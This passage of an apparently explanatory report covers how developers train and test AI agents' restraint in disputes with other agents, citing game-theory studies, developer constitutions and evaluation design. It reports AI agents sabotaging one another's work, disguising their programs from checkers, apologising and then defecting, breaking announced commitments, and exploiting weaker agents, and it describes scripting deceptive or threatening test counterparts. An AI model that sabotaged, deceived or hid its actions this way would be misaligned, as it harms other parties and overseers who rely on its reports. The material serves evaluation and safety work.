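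Ranking single messages also rewards words more than conduct. Mistral Large 3 apologised readily and often defected straight afterwards, and a rater who saw only the apologies might have approved of them. Ranking whole exchanges would be better, including whether the agent restored the file, kept its promise and contacted a person when the deadline passed. Otherwise a developer might get an agent that is polite while it does damage, or one that gives up valid claims because conceding sounds pleasant.

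Researchers are also using reinforcement learning to teach social skills directly. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) designs rewards for social intelligence, and *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains small models as sellers. But a skilled negotiator is not necessarily restrained. In the haggling study by Luca and colleagues, angry sellers got higher markups on the sales they completed, so a reward based only on the price of completed sales could teach an agent to be angry.

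### What developers' documents say

Some developers write down how they want their models to behave and use the document in training, as Anthropic does with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to create synthetic training examples and to rank responses. Written principles can therefore shape preference data by supplying the standard for comparing a model's replies.

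The constitution covers agents that are not Claude's principals, such as an agent that negotiates for someone else. Claude should be courteous to them "if they maintain basic courtesy also", and it does not have to follow their instructions. It can become suspicious of an agent that is clearly adversarial or acting with "ill intent". It should deal with AI systems using the same core values and judgment it uses with people in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences.

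This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. The migration agents thought it was clear that their rivals were adversarial, and at first they were wrong. The passage does not say how much evidence makes ill intent clear, or how a suspicious agent should return to normal. Conditional courtesy also has a risk familiar from tit-for-tat. If two agents are each courteous only while the other is, one message that sounds ruder than intended could end the courtesy on both sides. The text doesn't tell Claude to be rude in return, but a developer could remove the doubt by asking for courtesy however the other agent behaves and making only trust and help conditional.

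Anthropic writes that it will probably give more detailed guidance for settings with several AI models. It can do this through guidelines that supplement the constitution on particular issues, as long as they do not conflict with it. A guideline on disputes could specify when an agent should check a log, which responses need a principal's approval, and when the agent should resume cooperation.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI describes as centered on a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply. It also commits the company not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A chain of command can help an agent decide whose instructions to follow, but the agent may still not know whether to wait, withdraw or complain when another agent breaks a deal.

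It is hard to tell how much such documents change behaviour in a dispute. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and the migration experiment in August. Claude models in that experiment still sabotaged one another, but they might have behaved worse without the constitution's principles. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, only one with a passage on disputes, and compare how they behave.

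### Choosing a method

Multi-agent reinforcement learning has the strongest evidence of changing agents' conduct, because cooperation disappeared when researchers removed the key term. But that evidence comes from small models in two-player games. Prompts have worked in more realistic scenarios, and a developer can change them in minutes, but whoever runs the agent can leave them out. Written principles can cover situations that the training games leave out, and preference data can teach tone directly, but both still lack a controlled test in a dispute between agents.

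A developer who has to release an agent soon should therefore begin with a prompt. For example, the developer can instruct the agent to state what it knows, avoid threats and ask a person before it does anything irreversible. If the agent will deal with the same counterparts repeatedly, training it in repeated games is also worth trying and can take little compute. Each Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

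Building better games is likely to be harder than paying for the chips. The games should include mistaken moves, misleading logs, tools that can destroy a counterpart's work, and a person the agent can ask for help. Some counterparts should be patient cooperators, and the reward should fall when the agent exploits them. Until someone has trained agents in games like these, developers should not rely on training to stop an agent from using its administrator rights against another agent.

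## Testing how an agent behaves in a dispute

A developer who has trained or prompted an agent to show restraint still has to test whether it does. The test should include disputes with several kinds of counterpart, because the agent may handle some kinds well and others badly.

### Five counterparts

A cooperative counterpart with errors tries to cooperate, but one in ten of its moves comes out as the opposite of what it intended. The agent should check what happened and keep working with it. A persistent exploiter takes as much as it can whatever the agent does, so the agent should withdraw. A repeat offender defects, apologises, cooperates for a couple of rounds and defects again, so the agent should trust each new apology less.

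A learner shifts toward whatever behavior has brought it the most reward, as the small Qwen model did when it found a way to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. A counterpart with incompatible instructions has a task that rules out the agent's own, as in the migration experiment. This test should include some versions with a hidden compromise for the agent to find and some with no compromise, so that the agent has to ask a person.

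The first offence should look the same in every test, for example a missing file and one line in a log. Otherwise the agent could pass by recognising which counterpart it is facing.

### Scripting a bad counterpart

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to simulate uncooperative agents that testers can use as counterparts. It covers six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first, and panic buying. For each one, a language model writes five plans covering 12 rounds of messages and actions. Plans that break the rules are rejected, and the one that looks most profitable, persuasive and hard to detect is chosen, then revised after every round. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample runs.

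The researchers put one uncooperative agent in a group of four that shared a limited resource, such as a fishery. Cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds without overusing the resource, but one uncooperative agent could cause a collapse within one to seven rounds.

However, only groups running GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had that perfect record. With no bad agent, groups running Llama 3.3 70B lasted 8 rounds on average, and groups running Mistral 7B collapsed after one. Adding a bad agent cut the Llama groups to 2 rounds and made no difference to the Mistral groups. Developers should therefore run the test without the bad agent first, because otherwise they may blame it for a collapse that would have happened anyway. Even with a bad agent, one in five GPT-5-mini groups survived all 12 rounds.

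The quality of the script matters too. The researchers rated each group's overall health out of 100. One unchecked plan reduced the score from 100 to about 51, and the full method reduced it to about 16. An agent that copes with a crude exploiter may still fail against one with a better plan.

The punishment script can show whether the agent under test keeps to a clear limit and what it does after breaking one by accident. One published plan uses a grim strategy with a warning. The scripted agent takes no more than 8 units a round and warns the others that it will punish anyone who takes more. When another agent takes 15, the scripted agent takes 40 in every later round.

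These experiments measured whether the resource survived. A developer interested in disputes also needs to know whom the other agents blamed and how they responded. In the March 2026 version, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defences based on language models detected some of the behaviours but largely missed others. The test should therefore count both the exploiters an agent misses and the innocent agents it accuses.

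### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what can go wrong. The last column shows how an agent that always yields would score.

| Measure | How to count it | Agent that always yields |
|---|---|---|
| First strikes | Runs in which the agent does damage before suffering any | None |
| False accusations | Accusations against a counterpart that the tester knows is innocent | None |
| Relative harm | Damage done divided by damage suffered, in minutes of repair work | 0 |
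| Recovery time | Rounds between the counterpart's return to cooperation and the agent's | 0 |
| Loss to an exploiter | Points lost compared with refusing to cooperate from the start | The maximum |
| Hostile wording | Share of messages with a threat, an insult or an unsupported claim about motives | 0% |
| Referral | Share of decisions beyond its authority that the agent takes to its principal | 0% if it simply gives in |

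An agent that always yields gets a perfect score on five measures and the worst possible score on the other two. Its average on a scale from 0 to 100 would be 71, which might look better than the average of an agent that makes a few mistakes of each kind. The developer can avoid this problem by setting a minimum standard for each measure. The developer should also count unnecessary referrals, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would score 100% on the last measure.

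A calculation shows why the suite needs several counterparts. Suppose four simple strategies each play 12 rounds with the usual payoffs. The friendly counterpart defects once, by accident, in round 3. The exploiter always defects. The repeat offender defects in rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12, and would have earned 36 points if it had cooperated throughout.

| Strategy | Rounds of help withheld from the friendly counterpart | Own points against the exploiter | Repeat offender's points |
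|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| Grim | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Tit-for-two-tats never responds to the repeat offender, because the repeat offender never defects twice in a row. Tit-for-tat does respond, which makes reoffending slightly unprofitable. If the test includes only the friendly counterpart and the exploiter, tit-for-two-tats looks excellent.

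The friendly counterpart in this example follows a fixed script and never retaliates. If it played tit-for-tat itself, the single round of withheld help could start the long alternation described earlier. A developer should use counterparts that respond to the agent, or the test will miss feuds.

### How the prompt changes the result

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much an experiment's results depend on its prompt. They kept the game the same, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and varied the layout of the agent's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format in which the agent saw past rounds. They ran each version 30 times.

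The persona always told the agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff. Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Instructions with a moral framing generally raised cooperation, and the format of the agent's memory had only small effects.

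*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes revised figures published in October. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
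| Framing of the instructions | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the memory | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A developer who tried only one of these prompts could have judged it either one of the most cooperative models available or one of the least. This 75-point gap is larger than the 70-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's comparison. A result from a single prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, and is weak evidence that one model is more cooperative than another. The four models tested are older than today's strongest models, which may be more or less sensitive to the prompt.

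Single words in a test can also change how an agent behaves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three older open models always cooperated with copies of themselves when they had to answer with just a move. This stopped when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

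A developer should write each scenario in several ways, including a paragraph, a list and a version with neutral labels, and report the worst result as well as the average. If an agent leaves the other agent's files alone only when its instructions are in a paragraph, the developer cannot rely on its restraint, because customers will write their own prompts.

### What 120 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent commits no sabotage in 120 runs, the number Anthropic used for each model in the migration experiment. If the agent's true rate of sabotage is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 120 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2.5%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 2.5%, an agent involved in 1,000 disputes would commit sabotage in about 25 of them.

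Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit when there are more than about 30 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. Showing that harm occurs less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. An agent that commits sabotage once in 1,000 runs on average would get through 120 runs without an incident about 89% of the time.

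The same caution applies when a developer compares two agents. If one commits sabotage in none of its 120 runs and the other in three of its 120, that is only weak evidence that the first is safer. If both had the same true rate, all three incidents would still occur in the second agent's runs about 12% of the time.

Repeating one scenario also reveals little about how the agent behaves in others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Suppose the 120 runs are 12 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has only 12 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 2.5% to about 22%. Some repetition is still necessary, since *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that play between models is noisier than ordinary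 question-answering tests, where about five repetitions help a great deal. But once a scenario has had a few runs, adding a new scenario is usually more useful than repeating it again.

A clean record also depends on how carefully someone looked for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, makes this point about drug trials that report no side effects. Some migration agents disguised their programs, and a checker that reads only the agents' own reports would probably miss those programs. If a checker catches half of all sabotage, the true rate of sabotage could still be about 5% after 120 apparently clean runs.

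### Scoring actions apart from words

A developer cannot judge an agent by its promises alone. In one game in the study by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude proposed cooperation and then defected.

Counting broken promises is not enough either. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game about splitting a restaurant bill. Five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each agent does better individually by ordering the expensive meal. Before ordering, each agent makes a private plan and then announces an order to the others.

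In groups made up of a single model, Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements 98.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00. A test that counted only broken promises would have rated the two models about equally harmful.

Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. When one Claude Opus 4.6 agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive meals. The agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although they were no more cooperative than before.

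*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 24 games, offers a precedent for scoring agents' actions, reasoning and communication separately. It uses fixed rules to score what agents do, including how often they retaliate, and a language model to score their reasoning and messages. In the hardest games, GPT-5 pro scored 82 for its actions, 92 for its reasoning and 67 for its communication. One weakness is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models tested.

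A program can measure the damage an agent does in a dispute test by comparing the files before and after each run, without reading any messages. A separate judge can then rate the wording of the messages without seeing what the agent did. This keeps a gracious apology from making a deleted file look less serious, and a blunt but accurate complaint from counting as an attack.

### Why tests against copies can mislead

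Another copy of the agent is the easiest counterpart to set up, but a model may treat a copy differently from a stranger. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma how similar the other player was. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never cooperated above that. An agent that knows or guesses it is facing a copy may therefore behave much better than it would with another company's agent.

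Copies of an agent tend to make the same choice, which can also distort a test. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that this tendency helps when both players need to choose the same thing and hurts when they need to choose differently. For example, two copies that find an unclaimed task might both start it or both leave it to the other. If an agent will mostly meet other models, testing it against copies of itself could exaggerate this problem.

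A test with copies can exaggerate the effect of a prompt too. Rewriting GPT-5.2's persona as a list instead of a paragraph changed its cooperation by 75 points against a copy with the same persona, but by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs. Of the four models Ye and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek was less sensitive to the prompt against a copy than against the programs.

The most serious risk of testing an agent in a group of its own copies is that the test may not reveal how easily other agents can exploit it. In the restaurant game, Llama agents did very well together. But when Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while the Claude agents did not. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after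 hearing everyone else, made its results slightly worse.

Developers should still test agents against copies, since agents will sometimes face them, but report those results separately. They should also test the agent alone among several agents of another model and record each agent's score. The average in the group with one Llama agent was 2.10 points, slightly more than the 2.00 that each agent gets when everyone orders expensively, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the exploitation.
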